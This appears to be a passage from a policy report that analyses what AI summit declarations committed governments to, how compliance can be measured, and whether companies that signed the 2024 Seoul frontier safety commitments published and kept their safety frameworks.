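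From 2012, groups of countries also offered joint pledges called "gift baskets", which let willing governments go further without waiting for the rest. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported that 35 countries promised at the 2014 summit to implement the International Atomic Energy Agency's principles and recommendations for securing nuclear and radiological material. Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama's last nuclear security summit* counts 13 gift baskets in 2016, many of which built on earlier ones. In one, 27 states committed to national measures against insider threats at nuclear sites. In another, 29 states agreed to attend two workshops and share best practices on cybersecurity. The summits allowed both mutual commitments and simple exchange, and each government could choose how much of each it wanted.

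Countries kept many of these promises. Within about a year of the first summit, they had completed roughly 60% of their national pledges, according to a count cited by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The White House's *Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) counts over 260 national commitments from the first three summits and says countries had carried out more than three quarters of them. They made nearly 90 more in 2016. However, the White House was assessing its own project, and such counts give completing a training course the same weight as removing enough uranium for a bomb.

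The nuclear material that countries gave up or secured is better evidence. Serbia and Chile gave up their highly enriched uranium after the first summit, and Kazakhstan secured enough uranium and plutonium for 775 weapons. Ukraine removed over half of its highly enriched uranium in 2010 and later gave up the rest. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Materials* counts more than a dozen other countries that have given up their highly enriched uranium since the summits began. In 2014 Japan pledged to eliminate over 500 kilograms of uranium and plutonium, much of it well suited to a makeshift bomb.

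The voluntary pledges also helped bring a binding agreement into force. Laura Holgate, who helped run the summits for the White House, reports in *Nuclear Security Summits* that ratifications of a 2005 amendment to the main treaty on protecting nuclear material rose fivefold between 2009 and 2016, enough for it to take effect. She is not a neutral judge, but the number of ratifications is easy to check. The treaty text already existed, however, so governments only had to ratify it.

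Some of this would have happened without the summits, since Holgate says they followed decades of similar work. The Arms Control Association credits the summits with using foreign leaders' wish for good relations with Obama to overcome political obstacles that had lasted for years. The pledges were voluntary, but leaders who kept them could expect some goodwill from Washington, and those who returned without results had to explain this to the American president.

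An AI summit could copy the format fairly easily. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Security Summits* notes that an international programme on health security later adopted the gift baskets under another name. Switzerland could ask every government to bring one specific promise to Geneva, such as publishing its test methods or naming an office to receive incident reports, and ask the United Arab Emirates to put the results on the agenda in 2028. This might be enough for problems that resemble a coordination game, or where governments mainly lack staff and skills.

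The voluntary approach of the nuclear summits would do much less to restrain an AI race. Chile could give up its uranium without falling behind a rival, and every government at those summits wanted to keep bombs away from terrorists, but a country that holds back its best AI system may lose customers or military advantage to another country at the summit. The nuclear summits also had the same powerful sponsor throughout, while each AI summit has a new host with its own priorities. Even the nuclear effort lost its regular deadline for reporting progress when Obama left office. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation later warned that gaps in security remained and urged states to keep making commitments.

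Nuclear material is also much easier to check than AI models. Officials can weigh uranium, watch it leave the country and be fairly confident that it won't come back unnoticed, but a developer can delete a dangerous model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on another computer.

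## What the declarations commit governments to, and how compliance is measured

Compliance can only be checked against specific commitments, so any check has to start with the wording of the declarations. The British government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on its website. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), on the Australian government's website, contains three texts: the leaders' declaration, an annex on the science of AI safety, and a longer statement that ministers agreed the next day. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris statement with its first list of signatories, and India's Ministry of External Affairs publishes the New Delhi Declaration with an updated list.

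| Text | Endorsers | Notable absences | Strongest wording about governments | Deadline | Follow-up | Step on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | None among those present | "Resolve to" cooperate on frontier risks | None | Another meeting in 2024 | Shared assessment of facts |
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | China, India and most other Bletchley countries | "Will" include more stakeholders; "strive to" cooperate on safety research | None | Paris summit | Common practice |
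| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China, Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed Bletchley | "Are committed to" supporting innovation and AI education; "plan to" identify risk thresholds | Threshold proposals before Paris, as an "ambition" | Paris summit | Common practice, with an attempt at mutual commitment |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | At first 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom | "Reaffirmed their commitment" to start a UN dialogue and a scientific panel | None | Four other AI meetings | Mostly talk, with one mutual commitment |
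| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Nigeria, Türkiye, South Africa | "Remain committed to" shared aspirations | None | No meeting named | Talk, plus tools that could lead to common practice |

At Bletchley, governments agreed mainly on a description of the danger. They wrote that the most capable AI systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. *From Turing to Tomorrow* counts this as the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. But each country was to build its own policies, and the governments accepted that these might differ.

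A smaller group went further on the second day. *Safety Testing* (2023), the British chair's statement, lists ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies or laboratories that recognised the importance of governments and developers working together. Six months later, the same ten countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Declaration, in which they supported each other's safety institutes and hoped to link them in a network. So the summit series had something like a core group in its first year, but it did not include China, whose participation Velasco and colleagues consider essential.

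The Paris statement mostly lists priorities and things that participants had already discussed or launched. Its one specific promise for all governments is to start the UN's Global Dialogue and scientific panel.

### From "take note" to "commit"

By convention, some verbs in diplomatic texts are stronger than others. The weakest is "take note of", which implies no approval. Governments that "recognize" something accept that it is true or important. "Welcome" and "support" express approval, while "aim", "intend" and "plan" describe what a government expects to do. "Commit to" and "resolve to" are promises, and "shall" is the usual word for a duty in a treaty.

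The commitments in the New Delhi Declaration are mostly weak. Governments take note of most of the summit's instruments and "recognize the importance of security in AI systems", which few, if any, would dispute. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

The only strong verb is in the last sentence, where governments "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations". It is hard to imagine how a government could fail to do this. A government that cancelled its AI training programme and closed its safety institute could still say it was advancing the aspirations in other ways.

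The action promised can matter more than the verb that introduces it. The ministers in Seoul were "committed to" promoting AI education and supporting an environment for innovation, which most of them were already doing. They had only a plan for the dangerous abilities of frontier models. Qualifiers also weaken promises. At Bletchley, governments resolved to identify and understand frontier risks and to act on them "as appropriate", which each government can define for itself.

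EU records show how early officials settle the wording. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that the EU's member states unanimously approved the Paris statement on the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened, in a procedure started only the day before. The Council filed the decision as the approval of a non-binding instrument. For New Delhi, the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft that officials circulated nine days before the text's official date. The final version differs from it only in a few corrections of spelling and grammar, so the leaders' discussions in New Delhi didn't change the declaration's substance.

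### What became of the risk thresholds

The most testable promise governments have made at an AI summit is their plan in Seoul to work on shared risk thresholds. The ministers gave two examples of abilities that might make a model severely dangerous: giving meaningful help to a terrorist group that wants chemical or biological weapons, and escaping human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

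The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society, but the Paris deadline applied only to an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration". Even if the ministers had met it, governments could have turned the proposals down.

The British government described this more boldly in its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which said countries had agreed for the first time "to develop shared risk thresholds". MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) described the result similarly and noted that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement. Anyone who read only the announcement could reasonably have expected governments to agree on actual thresholds.

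In Paris nine months later, governments only noted "the voluntary commitments" from the earlier summits. They published no proposals and set no new date. The New Delhi Declaration doesn't contain the words "threshold" or "risk". The summits have not set a common threshold or a current deadline for one, or made anyone responsible for writing it. Most existing thresholds are ones that companies have set for themselves in their safety frameworks.

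France and India had both agreed to the plan by endorsing the ministers' statement in Seoul, but each then hosted a summit that dropped the thresholds. Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, the next two hosts, endorsed the statement as well. Either could put the thresholds back on the agenda by pointing to that statement, which the United States, Britain and India also endorsed.

### Why the count varies, and why Washington changed its answer

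Newspapers have given different figures for the number of countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's electronics and IT minister, said on 21 February that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn correctly reported 86 countries, but the headline on Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, counted all 88 endorsers as countries.

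Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) quotes an official statement that calls all 91 countries, although two were organisations. The ministry's list has since grown to 92, with 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The Paris figures have the same problem. The first list had 58 countries and two organisations, but AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) cites the French presidency's total of 61 countries.

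The United States is on one list and not the other, which is more interesting than the exact number. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported on the day that neither country had immediately explained its decision. According to Dawn, the American government warned that regulation could hold back innovation. The final text also met only one of the three reported American conditions. It left out existential risk, but it referred to the UN repeatedly and discussed AI and the environment.

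The New Delhi text suited the American government much better. It doesn't mention the UN, human rights or safety, and it treats AI's use of energy and natural resources mainly as a reason to make systems more efficient. It endorses "industry-led voluntary measures" and respect for national sovereignty. The day before India released the declaration, Michael Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", and the United States signed a separate declaration with India favouring an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

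China had little reason to object either, because the emphasis on sovereignty and access for developing countries is close to what it had asked for in its own 2023 initiative.

Britain's behaviour is harder to explain. A government spokesperson said the Paris statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal well enough with national security. That seems to call for a stronger text, but a year later Britain endorsed one in New Delhi that is no clearer on governance and mentions security only in general terms. Perhaps Britain had also wanted to avoid a public split with Washington in Paris, which wasn't a concern in New Delhi.

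Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told reporters that the American signature showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and thought the most important thing was that there were any at all. Kak's description fits the declaration's wording better. Russell's view would look stronger if a later summit built something more definite on this text, as Seoul did after Bletchley.

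### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe's convention on AI belongs in the most binding category. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, outlines its chapters, which include legal remedies, risk and impact management, and international oversight. A person harmed by a government's AI system should therefore have somewhere to complain, which no summit declaration offers.

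Even so, states have a good deal of freedom in how they address the risks from private companies' AI systems, though they must address them. Their choices appear in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies directly, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on its existing AI Act, so joining the treaty may change fairly little for companies there.

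The convention opened for signature in September 2024. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU, but not China. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit. The summit may have given them an occasion to accept something more demanding than its own declaration. However, signing a treaty mainly obliges a state not to undermine the treaty's purpose. A state must ratify the treaty to take on its full duties, and neither Canada nor Japan had done so.

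Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. It needed the European Parliament's consent, which passed by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. It therefore needs at least four more, and at least three of those must come from member states because the EU isn't one. Even if all the required ratifications came in December 2026, the waiting period would delay the start until April 2027.

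More than two years after the first signatures, nobody yet has a duty to carry out the convention, whereas the EU's members approved the Paris statement in two days. Abbott and Snidal describe this kind of delay as a drawback of hard law. But the delay also suggests that the promise is a serious one, because a parliament that debates a treaty and votes on it expects the treaty to have consequences. A minister can take note of a playbook without a parliamentary vote.

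### Military AI and the cost of being specific

The separate summits on military AI show what can happen when a voluntary text becomes more demanding. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from a Singaporean school of international studies, compares the three meetings so far. (REAIM stands for Responsible AI in the Military Domain.)

| Summit | Outcome document | States endorsing | United States | China |
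|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, 40 by 26 February | No | No |

Of the 85 states that attended the A Coruña summit, fewer than half had endorsed the document three weeks later. It contains 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. Governments would also share information about how they oversee military AI, where national security allows.

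None of this is binding, but some governments felt uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, said Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process (*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Reuters report in Dawn, 2026). The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma".

Several delegates gave another explanation, tension between the United States and its European allies. Both explanations could be true, since the text became more concrete as relations worsened, and three summits are too few to separate the two causes. But bad relations can't be the only cause, because two weeks later the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, alongside nearly all of Europe. Evidently they could still sign a joint text if it required little of them and concerned a less sensitive subject than weapons.

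The drafters in A Coruña had already left out the hardest ideas recommended by an expert commission set up through the earlier summits: a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts. The binding agreement had little chance because all nuclear-armed states had voted against or abstained on a UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons the year before.

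RSIS treats the number of endorsements as a measure of how far states will accept limits on military AI. This works only if the texts are about equally demanding. In February 2026, one summit got 40 endorsements for 20 principles on weapons, while the New Delhi summit got about 90 for a declaration that set no definite tasks. Judged by endorsements alone, New Delhi was more than twice as successful. A host can nearly always raise the number by deleting whatever reluctant governments dislike. If hosts do this, the weakest agreements will get the most endorsements.

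Attendance is even weaker evidence. Governments may attend because they consider the subject important or because they want to meet the other attendees. More than half of the delegations in A Coruña left without endorsing anything.

### How the G7's promises get their scores

Nobody regularly scores governments on how well they comply with AI summit declarations. The most developed method for similar scoring comes from the G7 Research Group, a network of scholars, students and professionals based at the University of Toronto. It has published reports on G7 compliance every year since 1996, and its volunteers receive no direct funding for the work.

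The latest full report, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), covers the commitments G7 leaders made in Canada in June 2025. Analysts chose 20 of the 148 commitments and searched public documents and news reports for what each member had done about them by 1 June 2026. The EU counts as a member, so each commitment gets eight scores. A member receives +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment.

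The group averages the eight scores and converts the result to a percentage by adding 1 and multiplying by 50. An average of +1 becomes 100%, 0 becomes 50% and −1 becomes 0%.

One commitment was to sustain investment in programmes that help small and medium-sized companies adopt AI. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the EU each scored +1, and Japan and the United States scored 0. The average score is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, which converts to (0.75 + 1) × 50 = 87.5%, which the group rounds to 88%.

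| Commitments from the 2025 G7 summit | Score by late December 2025 | Score by 1 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI for small and medium-sized companies | 75% | 88% |
| AI for secure and affordable energy systems | 81% | 88% |
| Average of the six scored digital commitments, including these two | 83% | 91% |
| Average of all 20 scored commitments | 75% | 80% |

Scores were also high for earlier summits. *G7 France*, a collection for the 2026 summit in Évian, gives 97% compliance with the digital commitments of 2023 and 94% with those of 2024. Taken at face value, these figures mean that G7 governments keep nearly all their promises about digital technology.

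The percentages are easy to misread, though, because each partial effort counts as half. The 20 commitments and eight members produce 160 individual scores, of which 106 are +1, 45 are 0 and nine are −1. Members therefore complied fully in about 66% of cases, but the overall score is 80%. If every member began work on every commitment and completed none, the G7 would score 50%.

The AI results also rest on a small sample. Scott, in *G7 France*, counts 70 technology commitments from the 2025 summit, of which just over 67%, or about 47, concerned AI. Only two of the 20 commitments in the compliance report mention AI. Compliance with the other 45 or so could have been much higher or much lower. Because analysts depend on public information, a government that announces everything it does also has an advantage over one that works quietly. The group does invite corrections and will change a score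 if new evidence appears.

A bigger problem is that vague promises are easy to keep. A government that already helped small companies adopt AI could "sustain" its investment by not cancelling the programme. All eight members scored +1 for promoting investment in quantum technology, which each could do in almost any way it liked. By contrast, the lowest score, 31%, went to a promise that is easy to check, which was to write a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with criteria for a minimum standard.

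This rule has exceptions. Members scored only 56% on a loosely worded promise to promote a common understanding of transnational repression (governments threatening or attacking their critics abroad). Still, a leader who cares about next year's score has a reason to promise less, or to promise what the ministry is doing anyway.

Applying the method to the AI summits would make this problem worse. Every endorser of the New Delhi Declaration complied with the parts that only "take note" of something simply by signing, so an analyst would have to give them all full marks on those parts. The Seoul plan for thresholds could receive almost any score. A lenient analyst might find enough research on dangerous capabilities to call it work in progress and give 50%, while a strict one would look for proposals made before the Paris summit, find none and give 0%. Both would be using the scale correctly,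 because the ministers never said how much collaboration would fulfil their commitment.

The G7 Research Group also rates summits against their goals, most recently in its *G7 2026 Evian Summit Goals Meet and Set Report* (2026). It takes those goals partly from the host's published agenda and partly from earlier commitments and national policy speeches. The ratings help show whether a host got what it wanted, but a host with modest goals will find it easier to do well, and reaching a goal at the summit doesn't mean that governments will act on it afterwards.

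### What would have happened anyway

Even a definite promise that every government keeps doesn't prove that the summit made a difference. In Paris, governments reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly created it six months later, so an analyst would have to rate the signatories as fully compliant. But UN members had already agreed to the Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, five months before Paris. The General Assembly also acted by consensus, so even the two best-known governments that had refused to sign in Paris didn't block it. The Dialogue would probably exist even if the Paris summit had never taken place.

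Researchers can only estimate what would have happened without a summit (the counterfactual), and compliance scores don't include such an estimate. This matters because governments choose what to sign. A country that already plans to spend money on AI training will readily endorse a declaration in favour of it, and will then appear to have complied.

One way to estimate a declaration's effect is to compare countries that endorsed it with similar countries that didn't, both before and after the summit. Suppose that the share of New Delhi endorsers with a national programme to retrain workers for AI rises from 30% before the summit to 40% in 2028, while the share among similar countries outside the declaration rises from 15% to 25%. The gap of 15 percentage points in 2028 would be misleading on its own, because it was the same before the summit. Both groups rose by 10 points, so the comparison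 gives no sign that the declaration had any effect.

Such a test needs a promise specific enough to measure, a record of what governments were doing beforehand, and a comparison group that would probably have developed in the same way. A comparison group is hard to find for New Delhi. Ninety countries endorsed the declaration, and the larger countries that didn't include Nigeria, Türkiye and South Africa, which differ in many ways from one another and from most endorsers. Practices can also spread to countries that didn't sign, which would hide a real effect. Countries that join late, as New Zealand did with Bletchley, might help a little, because researchers could look for a change around the date of joining. But one or two such cases would be weak evidence.

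A statistical comparison is very unlikely to work for frontier AI, because only a few governments have authority over leading developers and no other country is a good control for the United States or China. Researchers would have to reconstruct individual decisions instead. If a government created a testing programme after a summit, researchers would want to know when officials first proposed it, whether the finance ministry had previously refused to fund it, and whether anyone argued in writing that the minister needed it for the summit. They can find this in cabinet papers like those Switzerland released and fill some of the gaps through interviews, although officials who worked on a summit may overestimate its effect.

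The date work began and any change of plan as the summit approached are better evidence of a summit's influence than the date of an announcement, because governments, like companies, save good news for summits. If a testing programme already had a budget and staff a year earlier, the summit probably affected only the announcement. If the finance ministry rejected the programme in March and approved it in May because the prime minister had to present something in Seoul, the summit very likely mattered.

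Governments could make compliance much easier to measure by publishing what they already plan to do before the Geneva summit. An outside group could then compare those plans with what governments promise at the summit and what they have done a year later. Ministers may dislike this because it would make it harder to present an old programme as a new commitment.

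## Whether companies kept the promises they made at summits

Companies' summit promises are easier to check than governments' in one respect, because the companies' most important promise was to publish a document by a fixed date, and it is easy to check whether a document exists.

At the earlier Bletchley summit, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had reportedly not given Britain's safety institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The magazine asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. The department replied that the new agreements from Seoul "speak for themselves".

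### What the companies promised in Seoul

AGORA's archived copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the 16 organisations that signed in May 2024. Ten were North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China. MLex (2025) reported that the British government added Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

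The text has eight numbered commitments, grouped under three outcomes:

- **Managing risk (I to V).** A company assesses the risks of its frontier models, sets thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explains how it will stay below them. It also sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and keeps investing in its ability to do all this.
- **Accountability (VI).** It assigns people and resources to the work and keeps its internal rules under review.
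- **Transparency (VII and VIII).** It tells the public how it is carrying out the commitments, shares more sensitive details with trusted bodies such as its home government, and explains what part outsiders play in checking its work.

Companies were meant to demonstrate these commitments in a safety framework due by the Paris summit. The strongest promise is in commitment IV, where companies agree "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds. The commitment makes no exception for a company whose rivals go ahead with such models.

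The text also lets companies set their own thresholds and change their approach as the science develops, provided they publicly explain the changes and their reasons for them.

### Who published a framework

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table combines this list, as it stood in December 2025, with the dates companies joined.

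| Outcome | Original signatories | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before Seoul | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | – |
| Published one after Seoul | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something related | IBM, Samsung | – |
| Published nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.AI |

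Twelve of the 20 signatories have a framework. All twelve were on METR's list by March 2025, a month after the deadline, although xAI's was a draft that it didn't finalise until August. IBM only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both among eight failures, which include all three Chinese signatories.

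Companies did worse under a stricter reading of the promise. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, checked the 16 original signatories a week after the Paris summit. Most had not fulfilled every part of the promise, according to its press release, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). Meta and xAI were among those that fell short, even though both had published something.

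More time hasn't helped much. In June 2026, Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Paris deadline applied to every signatory, including MiniMax and 01.AI, which signed three days before it. Some of the companies without a framework may still think the promise hardly concerns them, since it covers only models that match the most advanced ones. The Chinese companies also work under domestic AI rules, so they may be taking precautions even without a framework.

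### What the frameworks contain

A company could meet a deadline by publishing a short, vague document, so a framework's contents matter more than its date. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which elements each framework includes. Three of these elements closely match the Seoul text: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, conditions for halting deployment, and conditions for halting development.

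METR recorded only whether an element was present. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the risk-management non-profit SaferAI, 2025) assessed how firm and detailed the wording was. It scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation and grouped into four areas of equal weight. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% for an exemplary treatment, and "we may consider" earns less than "we will". Anthropic, for instance, scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance, which averages 34%.

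The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers more than safety frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. The experts chose how to weight the indicators. The last column of the table gives the grades for one of the six areas, safety frameworks.

| Company | Danger thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | SaferAI score | Framework grade, July 2026 |
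|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% | – |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% | – |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% | – |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% | – |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% | – |
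| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% | – |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% | – |

Only six of the 20 signatories had a framework with all three elements at the end of 2025. The same six lead SaferAI's ranking, with Microsoft level with Amazon, so the two methods broadly agree on which frameworks are the most complete. (SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 to write its framework, which came third.)

SaferAI's scores are very low, but its standards come from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already shown to be possible. Stelling and colleagues combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which scored 54%. The median real framework scored 18%, so a typical company could triple its score by matching the best of its competitors on each criterion.

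This counts against the view that summits mainly need to spread good practice. The frameworks are public, so anyone can read that G42 has a committee of senior managers for AI risk or that Anthropic has an executive responsible for its policy. Most of the other companies haven't visibly followed either example. They may have equivalents they don't mention, or they may not want a committee that can delay a product. In the second case, another session on best practices wouldn't change much.

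The thresholds are also vague. Under the Seoul text, it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one, but all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept, mostly because they rely on words like "severe" and "acceptable". When a company decides for itself what is acceptable, outsiders can't easily show that it has exceeded that limit.

A company may not follow even a precise framework. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual document describing them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that outsiders often can't tell whether companies follow their frameworks. It proposes independent reviews, which Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission. Anthropic's reviewers, however, check whether the company followed its procedures,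 not whether the procedures made its models safe.

### How the promises weakened

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards and, in some cases, to notifying law enforcement immediately. The August version says only that xAI "may" notify law enforcement, and it drops both the commitment to outside testing and the draft's specific capability thresholds. xAI released Grok 4 between the two versions, and the model's results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft's thresholds.

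Google DeepMind made its framework less precise too. One of its danger levels used to cover models that could speed up AI research substantially, for example to twice the pace of 2020–2024. The newer version keeps "substantially" but drops the figure. It also lets the company consider how little risk a release adds to the risk competitors' models already pose.

Under the Seoul text, companies may revise their frameworks but are required to give reasons. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes xAI and Google DeepMind made, so on their evidence both companies broke this rule. Anthropic followed it in February 2026 by explaining the new version of its policy, which no longer commits it to pausing on its own. Dropping that pledge is still hard to reconcile with commitment IV, which doesn't depend on what other companies do.

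Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that by the summer Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported their complaint that the companies were "moving the goalposts". One reviewer thought Anthropic's change had undermined frameworks across the industry. If each company may relax its rules when a competitor does, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them.

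The companies have a serious argument against fixed thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that such thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors continue with weaker safeguards. If the careful developer stops, less careful ones take the lead, and the world may be no safer.

But a mutual promise is supposed to solve this problem, and in Seoul each company had the word of 15 others that they would also stop. Companies that hold back only if others do are acting like cautious players in a stag hunt, which suggests that the leading companies didn't find the Seoul promises reassuring enough to rely on. They had little reason to, because nobody was checking. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that they would support a pause if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together under verifiable terms, but no summit has yet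 produced such terms.

### A parallel case from the White House

American companies made similar promises to the White House the year before the Seoul summit. Seven companies made them in July 2023, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second group that September. Apple joined in July 2024. The case is useful because it involved many of the same companies and researchers have scored the results in detail.

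In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Four of these cover the commitment on research into AI's risks to society: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company gets a point for each question if its own public documents show that it has done what it promised. If it has evidence for three of the four, it scores 75% on that commitment and adds three points to its total out of 30.

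Scoring 16 companies on 30 questions required 480 such decisions, based on documents available by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with four (13%).

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model. Three questions covered this commitment, so the 16 companies could have earned 48 points between them. They earned about eight, and 11 of them earned none.

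Some of those 11 may have excellent security that they prefer not to describe, and others hardly develop models. A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because the score reflects only public evidence. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments. The White House required companies to report publicly under only one of the eight and set up no way to monitor the rest. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within a set period, such as six months, what they have done to keep each promise and what they changed because of it.

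The Seoul commitments were easier to check because they required companies to publish a document by a deadline. This is probably why METR could show who had published a framework in a short list, while Wang and colleagues had to search hundreds of documents. But this advantage applies only to publication, since finding out whether a company really halts a dangerous project is at least as hard as finding out how it guards its model weights.

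### Did the Seoul deadline make a difference?

Three of the 16 original signatories already had frameworks, and seven of the other 13 had published one by March 2025. Two of the four later signatories had also published one, but they may have signed because their frameworks were nearly ready.

The timing suggests that the deadline mattered. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks, and METR (2025) added nine more the following March. Some came out in the week of the Paris summit. The companies behind the new frameworks included a social media company, a chip maker and a Korean search company, and it is unlikely that they all decided independently to write this unusual kind of document within a few months.

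They might instead have been preparing for European law, which has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI since August 2025. The summit may have led some companies to produce a document about six months before they would have needed it anyway. This explanation fits Meta less well, because it published a framework for the Paris summit but later declined to sign the EU's code of practice.

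Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, and neither has published a framework. This is a rough comparison with the companies that signed, because two companies are a very small group and the signatories were probably more willing to write a framework in the first place.

Signing without publishing a document seems to have made almost no difference. In 2026, the reviewers gave a D− for safety frameworks to both Z.ai, which had signed, and Alibaba, which hadn't. They gave an F to Mistral, which had signed, and to DeepSeek, which hadn't.

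Most likely, the deadline made several companies write frameworks earlier than they otherwise would have, and perhaps led a few to write one they otherwise wouldn't have written at all. The companies' internal emails from the months before Paris could settle this.

### From voluntary promise to law

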